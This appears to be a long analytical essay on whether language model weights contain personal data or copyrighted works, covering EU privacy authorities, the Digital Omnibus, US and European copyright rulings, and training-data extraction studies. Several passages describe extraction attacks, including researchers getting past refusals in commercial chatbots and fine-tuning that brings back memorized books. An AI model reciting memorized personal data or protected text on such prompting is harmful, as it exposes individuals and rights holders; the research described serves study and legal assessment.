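The same argument would imply that a text file containing the name "Mia Müller" holds no information about her, because the file stores her name as numbers that stand for single letters, and no single letter identifies anyone. The example also covers only two neighboring tokens, whereas a language model predicts each token from all the text before it. If the training data often gave Mia Müller's address, the weights might make "12" very likely after her name and street, even if "12" is not especially likely after other street names, and that would be information about one person.

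The commissioner adds that a model is not like an encrypted file, because no key restores all the training data. That is correct, but the lack of a key doesn't protect someone whose phone number is among the parts that people can recover.

### Hamburg's answer to the extraction studies

The paper acknowledges that researchers have made models reproduce training data. It associates this reproduction with models fine-tuned for specific tasks, although researchers had also extracted a real person's phone number from GPT-2, which had no post-training. It also warns that a match with training data may be a coincidence, which could explain a common name or a plausible job title but is unlikely to explain a phone number.

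The commissioner's better reply relies on a 2016 Court of Justice ruling that data is not personal if identifying someone would be illegal or would take disproportionate time, cost and labor. The commissioner argued that extracting data from a model may meet both conditions, because an attacker needs expertise and bypassing a developer's protections might break German criminal law. The researchers who attacked ChatGPT in 2023 spent only about $200 on queries, but the commissioner objected that this sum leaves out their skill, their working time and the comparison of the output with nine terabytes of text.

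The comparison was expensive because the researchers wanted to prove memorization without having ChatGPT's training data. Mia Müller can recognize her own address without such a comparison. The developer usually has the training data, and the legal test covers what both the developer and outsiders could do. The criminal-law argument is also much weaker for models whose weights anyone may download and test.

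Hamburg's conclusion was false when made if it meant that nobody can recover personal information from a model, and it was disputed from the start as a claim about what counts as personal data in law. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called it controversial. That October, the authority in Baden-Württemberg wrote that numbers used to encode data can identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. As a compromise, the law firm VISCHER proposed in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output.

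### The European Data Protection Board's test

In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The Board answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted on December 17. It wrote that training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. The opinion's footnotes cite the studies that extracted training data from GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

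According to the Board, a model can count as anonymous if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, is "insignificant". The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Hamburg and the Board cite the same paragraph of the 2016 ruling, but Hamburg applied it to language models as a class, while the Board wants evidence about each model.

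Suppose a bank wants to train a model on old emails from ten million customers and publish the weights. It could first leave out emails it doesn't need, replace names with codes and filter out account numbers. This helps, but a filter may miss an email that describes someone as the only dentist in a particular village.

For training, the Board mentions methods that reduce overfitting and, "crucially", privacy techniques such as differential privacy. The emphasis is right, since only differential privacy prevented memorization in the 2018 experiments with planted secrets. Output filters would help only if the bank kept the model on its own servers, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters.

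The bank would then attack its own model, for example by trying to make it recite emails or reveal whether a given person was in the training data. The Board warns that passing such tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tried. Before researchers found the unusual prompt that made ChatGPT recite training data, a test with ordinary prompts would have made it look much safer than it was.

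Testing a sample of customers wouldn't be enough either. If the model had memorized details about 0.1% of the customers, a random sample of 3,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. A clean result would make the bank fairly confident that the share is below 0.1%, but with ten million customers, that could still be nearly 10,000 people. Even testing every customer would only cover known attacks. Differential privacy is stronger evidence because it limits the effect of any one training example, and that limit holds for any attack.

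Finally, the bank would have to document all this, including who ran the tests and how the amount of training data compares with the number of weights. If the documents don't convince the authority, it can find that the bank has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any customer's details.

The test is demanding, and the Board gives no number for "insignificant". General chatbots may fail it from the start. The Board says a model designed to answer questions about specific people using personal data from its training cannot be anonymous, and chatbots routinely answer questions about living politicians.

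### Erasure and unlawful training

The two documents have very different practical consequences.

| Question | Hamburg | The Board |
|---|---|---|
| Does the GDPR cover a stored model? | No | Yes, unless the model is anonymous |
| Can erasure extend to the model? | No, only to inputs and outputs | Yes; an authority may even order the deletion of the whole model if that is proportionate |
| Does unlawful training affect another company that uses the model? | No | It can, unless the model is anonymous |

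The Board asks whether a company using someone else's model made appropriate checks, such as where the data came from and whether a court or authority had found a violation. Developers rarely publish all their training data, so the company may be able to do little more than look for known violations. If the developer has made the model anonymous, unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful, though an authority can still punish the developer. The Board adds that "a mere assertion of anonymity" is not enough to show that a model is anonymous.

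The opinion is guidance for national authorities, which should take "utmost account" of it when they investigate particular models. Germany's federal commissioner took a similar view of the technology when it opened a public consultation on AI models in July 2025, stating that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

### The Digital Omnibus

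EU lawmakers have since moved from asking whether models memorize personal data to considering what should follow if they do. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. The *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, acknowledges that a model may retain personal data. It also refers to sensitive data, such as health information, "memorised in the AI system or AI model".

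The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a new article would state that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of "legitimate interest". This existing legal basis does not require consent, but a company must weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. Training data could include sensitive data only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties.

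Under the last rule, a company has less need to deny that its model has memorized anything, because an effective filter could be enough. Relying on a filter works better for a chatbot on the company's own servers than for downloadable weights, because publishing weights that contain the data gives the data to third parties.

The privacy group noyb (2026) objected in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” for AI companies* that using personal data for AI would "automatically be lawful" and that the promised safeguards already exist in the GDPR. The first point goes further than Cornelißen's reading that companies must still weigh the interests of the people concerned. The second is fair about the right to object, which people already have when a company relies on legitimate interest, though the new text would extend that right to all uses of personal data for AI.

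The Commission had also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an organization that had no realistic way of identifying anyone from it. A company running someone else's model could have used that change to revive Hamburg's argument about effort. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). The member states kept the existing definition but added a similar rule for pseudonymized data, in which codes replace names. It is unclear whether a model's weights would count as such data.

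None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Parliament's factions were still far from agreement in early October.

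### The US Copyright Office on weights as copies

American copyright law raises a similar question about a different kind of content. A phone number can be personal data, but it is too short and factual for copyright to protect. Copyright may protect a memorized page of a novel even if the page contains no personal data. The U.S. Copyright Office addressed the question in its May 2025 report on AI training, which quotes the statements Google and OpenAI made in 2023.

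OpenAI had argued to the US Copyright Office that weights are just "large strings of numbers" reflecting statistical relationships. The Office did not accept this as a general description of models, replying that nothing in training seems to restrict a model to abstract patterns. It then applied the legal definition of a copy, which requires that the work be fixed and that people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. Weights are fixed because they do not change after training, and software can reproduce a memorized work from them. The Office therefore saw "a strong argument" that copying the weights also copies any works the model has memorized.

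The Office also declined to treat every model as a copy of everything it trained on. Music publishers had argued that a model is an "abstract agglomeration" of its training material and therefore a derivative work (a new version of existing works). The Office required evidence that a given model had retained substantial protected expression from a given work. The companies' claim about a single model may therefore be true for one book and false for another.

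This matters most for models that anyone can download. According to figures the Office cites, people downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than six million times in a month. If that version has memorized a novel, each download might infringe the novel's copyright, even if the person downloading it had no part in the training. But the Office was describing only the first stage of a case, and a defendant could still argue fair use.

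The report's authority is uncertain. The Office released it as a "pre-publication version" one day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, and one day before the administration reportedly fired the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use*, 2025). The Office had promised a final version without substantive changes. As of July 2025, none had appeared, and it was unclear how far the report would become Office policy (HHR Art Law, 2025).

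## Measuring how much of a book a model holds, 2025 to 2026

The US Copyright Office wanted evidence about a particular model and a particular work. Most extraction studies before 2025 could not supply it because they gave only examples of memorized text or an average over a whole dataset. Such an average can mislead badly. Llama 3.1 70B memorized only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used in training, but it memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Cooper and colleagues found this by measuring one book at a time. They released their study in May 2025 and later expanded it to 200 books from Books3 and 14 downloadable models.

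### From a probability to a number of tries

The usual test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a passage, picks the most likely token at every step and checks whether the next 50 match. The result is a yes or a no, so the test can miss a passage that the model would produce one time in three. Cooper and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens to get the chance of an exact match:

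p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Nobody has to sample thousands of answers, because running the model once over the passage gives all 50 numbers.

If the tries are independent, the chance of getting the passage at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The number of tries needed for a chosen chance of success c is therefore

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

For example, Llama 1 30B has a 35.2% chance per try of correctly finishing a famous sentence about "careless people" from *The Great Gatsby*. Seven tries are enough for a 95% chance of at least one correct completion, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.648) is about 6.9.

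To cover a whole book, the researchers tested a 100-token passage, moved ten characters forward and tested again, which took about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated how much of the book lay in passages that reached a given probability. The table shows the formula's results for four probabilities and Llama 3.1 70B's results for two novels, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*.

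| Chance of an exact 50-token match | Average probability per token | Tries for a 95% chance | Share of *Harry Potter* at or above this chance | Share of *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 87.1% | 2,995 | 96.3% | under 0.4% |
| 1% | 91.2% | 299 | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| 10% | 95.5% | 29 | 75.4% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 98.6% | 5 | 43.3% | 0.12% |

This method is impractical for copying a book, since it takes half the book as prompts to get the other half. The researchers got their nearly complete copy of *Harry Potter* by having the model continue from the opening, "Mr. and Mrs. D". The result scored 0.992 on a word-by-word comparison with the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The model tended to end the text after each chapter, so they also gave it the next chapter heading whenever it did.

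### Results by model and by book

The researchers drew half of the 200 books at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta. At the 0.1% level, less than 2% of most books was extractable, even from Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most of any model tested. The models produced little of David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* beyond the copyright notice.

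Models of similar size differed greatly on the same book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. A model can also train on a book without memorizing much of it. Pythia 12B and Llama 1 65B both trained on Books3, but at the 1% level Pythia had memorized 0.4% of *Harry Potter* and Llama had memorized 25.5%. As in earlier studies, larger models generally memorized more, and so did newer versions of Llama.

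### Four commercial products

A company that offers a model only through its own service need not reveal the probabilities the formula requires. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore relied on the text that four products returned in August and September 2025. The researchers tried to extract 13 books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. They supplied only a short opening passage from each book. They had to overcome some safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request.

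The table gives the matching words as a percentage of each book. To exclude chance matches, the percentages include only near-exact passages with at least 100 matching words.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5 | 9.4 | 14.8 | not run |
| *1984* | 95.5 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3 | 74.0 | 69.0 | 3.9 |
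| *The Hobbit* | 70.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| *Beloved* | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | not run |

The thirteenth book, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, is missing because no product continued even its opening correctly. For the first *Harry Potter* book, the figures in the paper's text, including 95.8% for Claude, are slightly higher than those in its detailed results.

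A small percentage of a book can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok produced is about 3,700 words, and Gemini's longest near-exact passage from *Harry Potter* was 9,070 words long.

The main run on *Harry Potter* cost about $120 for Claude, $8 for Grok, $2.44 for Gemini and $1.37 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was cheap partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. A more intensive run extracted more text from it, so its low scores partly reflect its refusals rather than what its weights contain. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each product and warn against ranking the models by these results.

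### What fine-tuning brings back

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, used fine-tuning, a small amount of further training, to test whether models' refusals hide memorized text. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, using Haruki Murakami's novels as examples. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 51 books by 32 other authors. On average, the models' answers contained 48.5% of a book's words in runs that matched the original text. GPT-4o reached 91.9% for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

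Those percentages are less dramatic than they sound. A run of matching words counted if it was at least five words long and appeared in any of 100 answers to the same summary. More than three quarters of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, or roughly 3% of an average test book. *Coraline* was an exception, with 68.9% of the book in runs of 50 or more.

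Liu and colleagues also compared each book with text that the models had written for unrelated books, and 11.1% matched. GPT-4o's score before fine-tuning, 7.4%, is therefore not evidence of memorization. The average of 48.5% is well above this baseline, but the baseline may be too low. A summary steers a model toward the right characters and events, so the model should reproduce more of the book's ordinary phrases by chance, even though the researchers discounted phrases that were already in the summary. A fairer comparison would use summaries of books published after the models' training.

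Their evidence that the text was already in the weights is stronger. In tests on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, whereas fine-tuning on machine-written stories brought out almost no long runs. They also tested Llama 3.1 405B at each stage of training. Before post-training, it reproduced up to 92% of a book by the same five-word measure. Post-training cut the scores to between 10.5% and 24.5%, but fine-tuning raised them again to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so post-training had mostly suppressed the text without removing it.

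### Could the model have guessed the text?

Sceptics compare extraction to a monkey at a typewriter, which would eventually type any book by chance. A more serious problem is that a model can guess predictable text without having memorised it. The best check is to run the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training ended and 5,000 from afterward. When the model had to produce ten tokens, it was right for 7.5% of the old passages and about 1.8% of the new ones. Guessing could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens, it was right for 0.74% of the old passages and one of the new ones, which turned out to have been in the training data.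 Cooper and colleagues name *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* among the studies that relied on matches too short to be convincing.

They also found that an earlier test, which looked for a short prompt that would make a model output a given quotation, proves nothing without a control. The test worked on Llama 2 13B with a well-known line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it worked just as well with something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained.

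For books, a later study compared each older title with a recent one by the same author. The control for *The Hunger Games* was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, with its quotations from "The Raven" removed because the model would have known them. Across four such pairs, Llama 3.1 70B never gave any 50-token passage of the new books' own prose a probability above 10⁻²¹. The original study's 0.1% threshold is 18 orders of magnitude higher, so luck is not a plausible explanation for passages that reach it.

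The researchers also used each new book to set a lower threshold for the book it was paired with. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. Each figure depends on the highest-scoring passage in one new book, and another new book might contain a more predictable passage. But with a threshold 100,000 times stricter, the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* was still 55.6%.

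This sense of "memorized" includes text that no one could reconstruct in practice. By the formula above, extracting a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ takes about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of success. At a thousand tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 tries per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word. Cooper and colleagues now reserve "extractable memorization" for text that passes both tests.

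### Are the examples just famous books?

The objection that the most striking examples are famous books is correct. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between the number of Goodreads ratings a book had and how much of it the models reproduced. Famous books have more copies and quotations online, and this repetition helps models memorize them. In *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye of Imperial College London found that near-duplicates, passages that differ in some words, also add to memorization. Removing only exact duplicates from the training data therefore leaves some of this repetition in place.

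Tests that require an exact match can miss memorization. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes a passage that the model could never produce exactly under the test's settings but had an 86% chance of producing with at most five tokens changed.

A model may also have learned a passage in a book without training on that book. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it reproduced only widely quoted passages, such as lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

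Quotations are a less likely source for hundreds of consecutive words. Liu and colleagues searched for their longest extracts in two web collections with more than eight trillion tokens in total. About 90% of the runs longer than 150 words had no exact match. The share without a match fell to about 13% when they ignored capital letters and punctuation, so more of the text could have come from the web than the first figure suggests, though it is in the models' weights whatever its source.

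### Does unusual use count?

Companies have called memorization a rare bug, and Ahmed and colleagues expected some readers to dismiss their experiments as atypical use. Their use was atypical, and extracting a copy of *Harry Potter* cost $120. That matters for how often ordinary users see copied text and who is responsible when they do. It doesn't change what the experiments show about the weights, because no request could bring out a book that the model had not memorized. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training, and none of the products could continue even its opening.

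Rare output can also reach many people when a model has many users. If a million people gave a model the start of a passage that it had a 0.1% chance of completing exactly, about a thousand would receive the rest word for word.

### How much room there is in the weights

Companies have also argued that a model is far too small to hold its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much models can memorize by training them on random data, which a model can predict only by memorizing it. The amount memorized stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier figure of about two bits per weight for factual knowledge, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits in a similar experiment with random labels.

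At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights could hold 252 billion bits, or about 31 gigabytes. The largest Llama 2 model has that many weights and was trained on two trillion tokens, which leaves about an eighth of a bit per token, too little for it to have memorized most of its training text.

One book needs very little of that space. The first *Harry Potter* book has about 82,000 words, or roughly 110,000 tokens. Even at a wasteful 16 bits per token, it would take up less than two million bits. If the model stored nothing else, it would have room for more than 100,000 books of that length, or about 30,000 at 0.8 bits per weight. Both calculations assume that results from much smaller models hold at this size, and neither measures how much of the space books actually take up.

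### The typical book and the extreme one

Researchers have recovered nearly complete copies of famous books from a downloadable model and from a commercial product, which is about the strongest evidence possible that a model can hold nearly all of a book.

Tests on downloadable models with short prompts recover little or nothing of a typical book. This contradicts the claim by some authors suing AI companies that a model is a giant copying machine that stores all their works. But short prompts can miss a great deal. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. They still could not extract long stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power* at any prompt length they tried.

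It is harder to judge how much of a typical book a commercial product holds, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books they expected models to have memorized. A fair estimate would need a random sample. Their runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost an average of $107 per book, so testing 200 random books could have cost about $21,000 for that model alone.

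## Copyright courts on whether a model contains copies, 2023 to 2026

A copyright lawsuit concerns particular works, so the judge needs to know whether a particular model contains a particular song or book, not how much of a typical work it contains. Until November 2025, courts rarely considered whether a model contained a work at all. Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. Most challenge the copying of works for training, and a growing number challenge outputs that resemble a work.

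Whether the model itself is a copy can change the result of a case. Suppose an American company trains a model on a German song and puts the model on a server in Germany. It made its training copies in the United States, where fair use may excuse them, and perhaps the model never outputs the song for any user. But if the weights contain the song, the company also has a copy of it in Germany, and anyone who downloads the weights makes another. Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* asked for the destruction of every model that incorporates its articles.

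### Andersen v. Stability AI

In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI and two more companies over image generators. They alleged that Stable Diffusion contained compressed copies of the billions of images in its training data, and that the model was therefore an unlawful adaptation of all of them. The companies answered that nobody could compress so many images into so small a program.

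In October 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims because he could not tell what the artists meant by compressed copies. He did not decide who was right, and he allowed the artists to amend their claims. If they meant that the model contained instructions for reconstructing the images, they had to say so and give facts that made it plausible. He let Andersen's separate claim that Stability had copied her work for training go ahead.

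The artists filed a new complaint with better evidence, citing extraction research and a boast by Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. In August 2024 Orrick let the copyright claims about the model proceed, reasoning that a work might be fixed in a model even if stored only as a mathematical representation. A court assumes at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so he ruled on whether the theory made sense and made no finding about what Stable Diffusion contains.

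Mostaque's boast exaggerated how much the model could reproduce, whereas AI companies usually understated it. Two gigabytes divided among two billion images is one byte per image, so the file could not have recreated every image. The boast still helped the artists, because a defendant has trouble calling a theory implausible when its own chief executive has promoted it.

Lemley and Cooper point out that the early American rulings rejected the claim that a model is by definition a derivative work of everything it trained on. That claim deserved to fail, because a model may keep nothing recognizable of most of its training data. It is much broader than the claim that a model contains a copy of one work it has memorized, though people sometimes read the 2023 dismissal as a finding that models hold no copies.

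### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors argued that Anthropic's trained models retained compressed copies of their books. Judge William Alsup assumed that this was true and that the models could have recited the books almost word for word, but he still ruled for Anthropic on training. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025), he wrote that if training "reasonably required making copies within the LLM or otherwise", those copies served a transformative use, meaning one with a new purpose, which counts toward fair use.

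The claim that models hold no copies did not affect the ruling in *Bartz*, because Alsup assumed the opposite. The outputs users received mattered more. Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users, and the plaintiffs did not allege that anyone had received an infringing copy. Alsup wrote that they "would have a different case" if the outputs had been infringing. Researchers have since extracted nearly all of *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though they had to bypass its safeguards.

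The words "reasonably required" may also cause problems later, because if a developer could train an equally good model that memorized less, the training did not require the extra copies. Researchers disagree about whether that is possible. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle the rest of the case, which concerned pirated books it had downloaded for a permanent library.

In November 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the claim in *Kadrey v. Meta* that Meta's Llama models were themselves adaptations of the plaintiffs' books, calling it nonsensical. By 2025 the plaintiffs were arguing, among other things, that Llama harmed their sales because it could output pieces of their books. The experts' tests showed that Llama could produce no more than about 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books, even with prompts designed to bring out training data. Chhabria held that this was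 too little to matter.

A month earlier, Cooper and his co-authors had released their evidence that Llama 3.1 70B held nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The two results are compatible because the court's finding covered only the plaintiffs' books, and J. K. Rowling was not a plaintiff. The researchers also tested *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff. Less than 0.4% of it lay in passages that the model would complete exactly at least once in a thousand tries. In a novel of 100,000 words, that would be fewer than 400 words, which may be more than the experts found but is too little to substitute for the novel. The study also tested books by two other plaintiffs, David Henry Hwang and Ta-Nehisi Coates, and the model reproduced little of them.

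Chhabria's finding therefore holds up for those books, but it would have been false about Llama in general when he made it. He noted that the case was not a class action and that his ruling affected only thirteen authors.

The finding decided the argument about lost sales from copied text, but not the whole case. Chhabria thought training on books without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing books even if it doesn't copy the ones it was trained on. These authors lost on that point because they presented too little evidence of market harm, as Lemley and Cooper also note.

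### Getty Images v. Stability AI

By the time of its trial in the English High Court, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK, according to *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Getty dropped its claims about training and outputs before the judge could decide them. That left secondary infringement, a rule for people who deal in infringing goods further down the supply chain, for example by importing them.

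For that claim, Getty had to show that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy". Under the British statute, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making the model involved copying its photographs, and that this was enough even if no photograph remained in the weights. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty did not claim that the model was a copy or that it stored copies.

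On November 4, 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an "article", but held that an infringing copy must contain a copy or have contained one at some time. Stable Diffusion did not "store or reproduce" the works, in the words quoted in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat. In her view, the weights were the product of patterns the model had learned.

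This reference counts Stability's claim that its model holds no copies as decisive, because Getty's remaining copyright claim failed on that point. But Getty had not contested it, so the ruling is poor evidence that the model holds no copies. Nearly three years before the ruling, researchers had used Stable Diffusion to generate 109 close matches to its training images. They weren't looking for Getty's photographs in particular, so Getty would have needed similar evidence about its own.

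The judge also found that early versions of the model had infringed Getty's trademarks in a few cases by putting Getty's watermarks on generated pictures. This is consistent with her finding on copyright, because Getty puts the same watermark on so many photographs that a model can learn it without memorizing any one of them.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

A week later, the Munich regional court ruled on the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over its models 4 and 4o. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. OpenAI argued that its models stored no specific training data and only reflected what they had learned from the whole dataset, and that users were responsible for any lyrics their prompts produced.

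The court compared the original lyrics with ChatGPT's answers to simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court inferred that the lyrics must have been incorporated into the model's weights, because they were too long and complex for the match to be chance. It held that this was legally a reproduction, whether or not anyone could locate a lyric within the model.

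This reasoning is sound for a long lyric, because an accidental match becomes less likely with every word. But a model can copy a repeated chorus from its own earlier output, so only the first appearance is good evidence, though that is usually enough.

The court rejected the argument that the model contained no copies, and this decided GEMA's claim about the model. OpenAI would have faced liability even without that finding, because the court also held that the outputs themselves were infringing.

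### GEMA v. Suno

In July 2026 the same Munich court decided a harder case about Suno, whose product turns a short text prompt into a song. GEMA sued only over the music, claiming that Suno's model had memorized six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". Conventus Law, a legal publication, gives a detailed account of the judgment.

Suno had trained on millions of complete recordings taken from YouTube. Its software rounds sound values to a limited set of levels before training, which discards fine detail. Nobody therefore claimed that the finished model contained the recordings. Suno went further and denied any storage, saying the weights held only learned patterns and had no room for even 1% of the training data.

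The court answered that GEMA had claimed only that the model contained six songs, not everything. A model can lose the recordings and still contain a copy of the songs, because a melody survives heavy compression. The court compared the weights to an MP3 file, which also discards detail, and held that what a model keeps of a work matters more than how much it keeps. In the OpenAI case it had described the lyrics as taken over completely, so this standard is looser.

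GEMA's prompts contained the lyrics, a style and the title, but no melody. Lyrics limit where the stressed notes fall, but a composer could still set the same words to entirely different music. The court concluded that a matching melody could only have come from the model.

Suno's better objection was that GEMA had repeated identical prompts between four and 176 times. The court replied that repetition does not steer a model, since the prompt, the weights and the probabilities stay the same. That is correct, but more tries also mean more chances of an accidental match. If an unrelated tune had a one in 1,000 chance of matching closely enough, 176 independent tries would produce at least one false match about 16% of the time, which would be a serious weakness in the evidence for one song.

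GEMA got matches for all six songs from 338 prompts. If the chance of an accidental match is again one in 1,000 per prompt, the probability of accidental matches for all six is far below one in a million. A control would have been more convincing still, such as the same kind of prompt with lyrics whose music the model had not been trained on, much as researchers compare old books with new ones. The court refused to appoint an expert because Suno had neither engaged with the memorization studies nor offered another explanation for the resemblance.

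The court based its finding on the model on German and EU law. It applied American law to the training in the United States, rejected fair use and did not decide whether the weights were copies. It distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because the training material in those cases had not reappeared in outputs.

The most far-reaching part of the judgment limits the EU's text and data mining exception, which lets developers copy works for automated analysis unless the owner opts out. The court held that the exception can cover copies made to assemble a training set but not works that end up in the weights. It added that if developers cannot prevent memorization with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. No known method guarantees that an ordinary model has memorized none of its training data, so most developers could lose the exception.

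### Facts, concessions and the meaning of "copy"

The English and German rulings look like opposite answers to one question, but the parties had put different questions to the courts.

| | *Getty v. Stability AI* | *GEMA v. OpenAI* | *GEMA v. Suno* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner said about storage | The model need not store a copy | The model holds nine lyrics | The model holds six compositions |
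| Were the works in the training data? | At least some of them | Yes, undisputed | Yes, undisputed |
| Proof that they were in the weights | Not part of the claim | Answers to simple questions | Melodies absent from the prompts |
| Finding | No copies | Copies | Copies |

The main difference is therefore what Getty chose not to argue. The cases also involve different models, which produce pictures, text and music, and each may have memorized some works and not others. Even a finding that Stable Diffusion holds no Getty photographs would not contradict a finding that GPT-4 holds the words of a famous song.

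The two courts may not disagree about the law. The English judge, Joanna Smith, required an infringing copy to contain the work, and the Munich court found that the models did contain the works, so both rulings fit the same rule. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* describes a legal contrast. Smith considered the data as the model stores it, whereas the German court considered what users could get out. Her description of the weights as learned patterns suggests she might have resisted the German approach, but she did not have to decide about patterns specific enough to reproduce a photograph. British law counts storing a work electronically as copying it, so a future claimant with good evidence that a work can be extracted from a model would have a reasonable argument.

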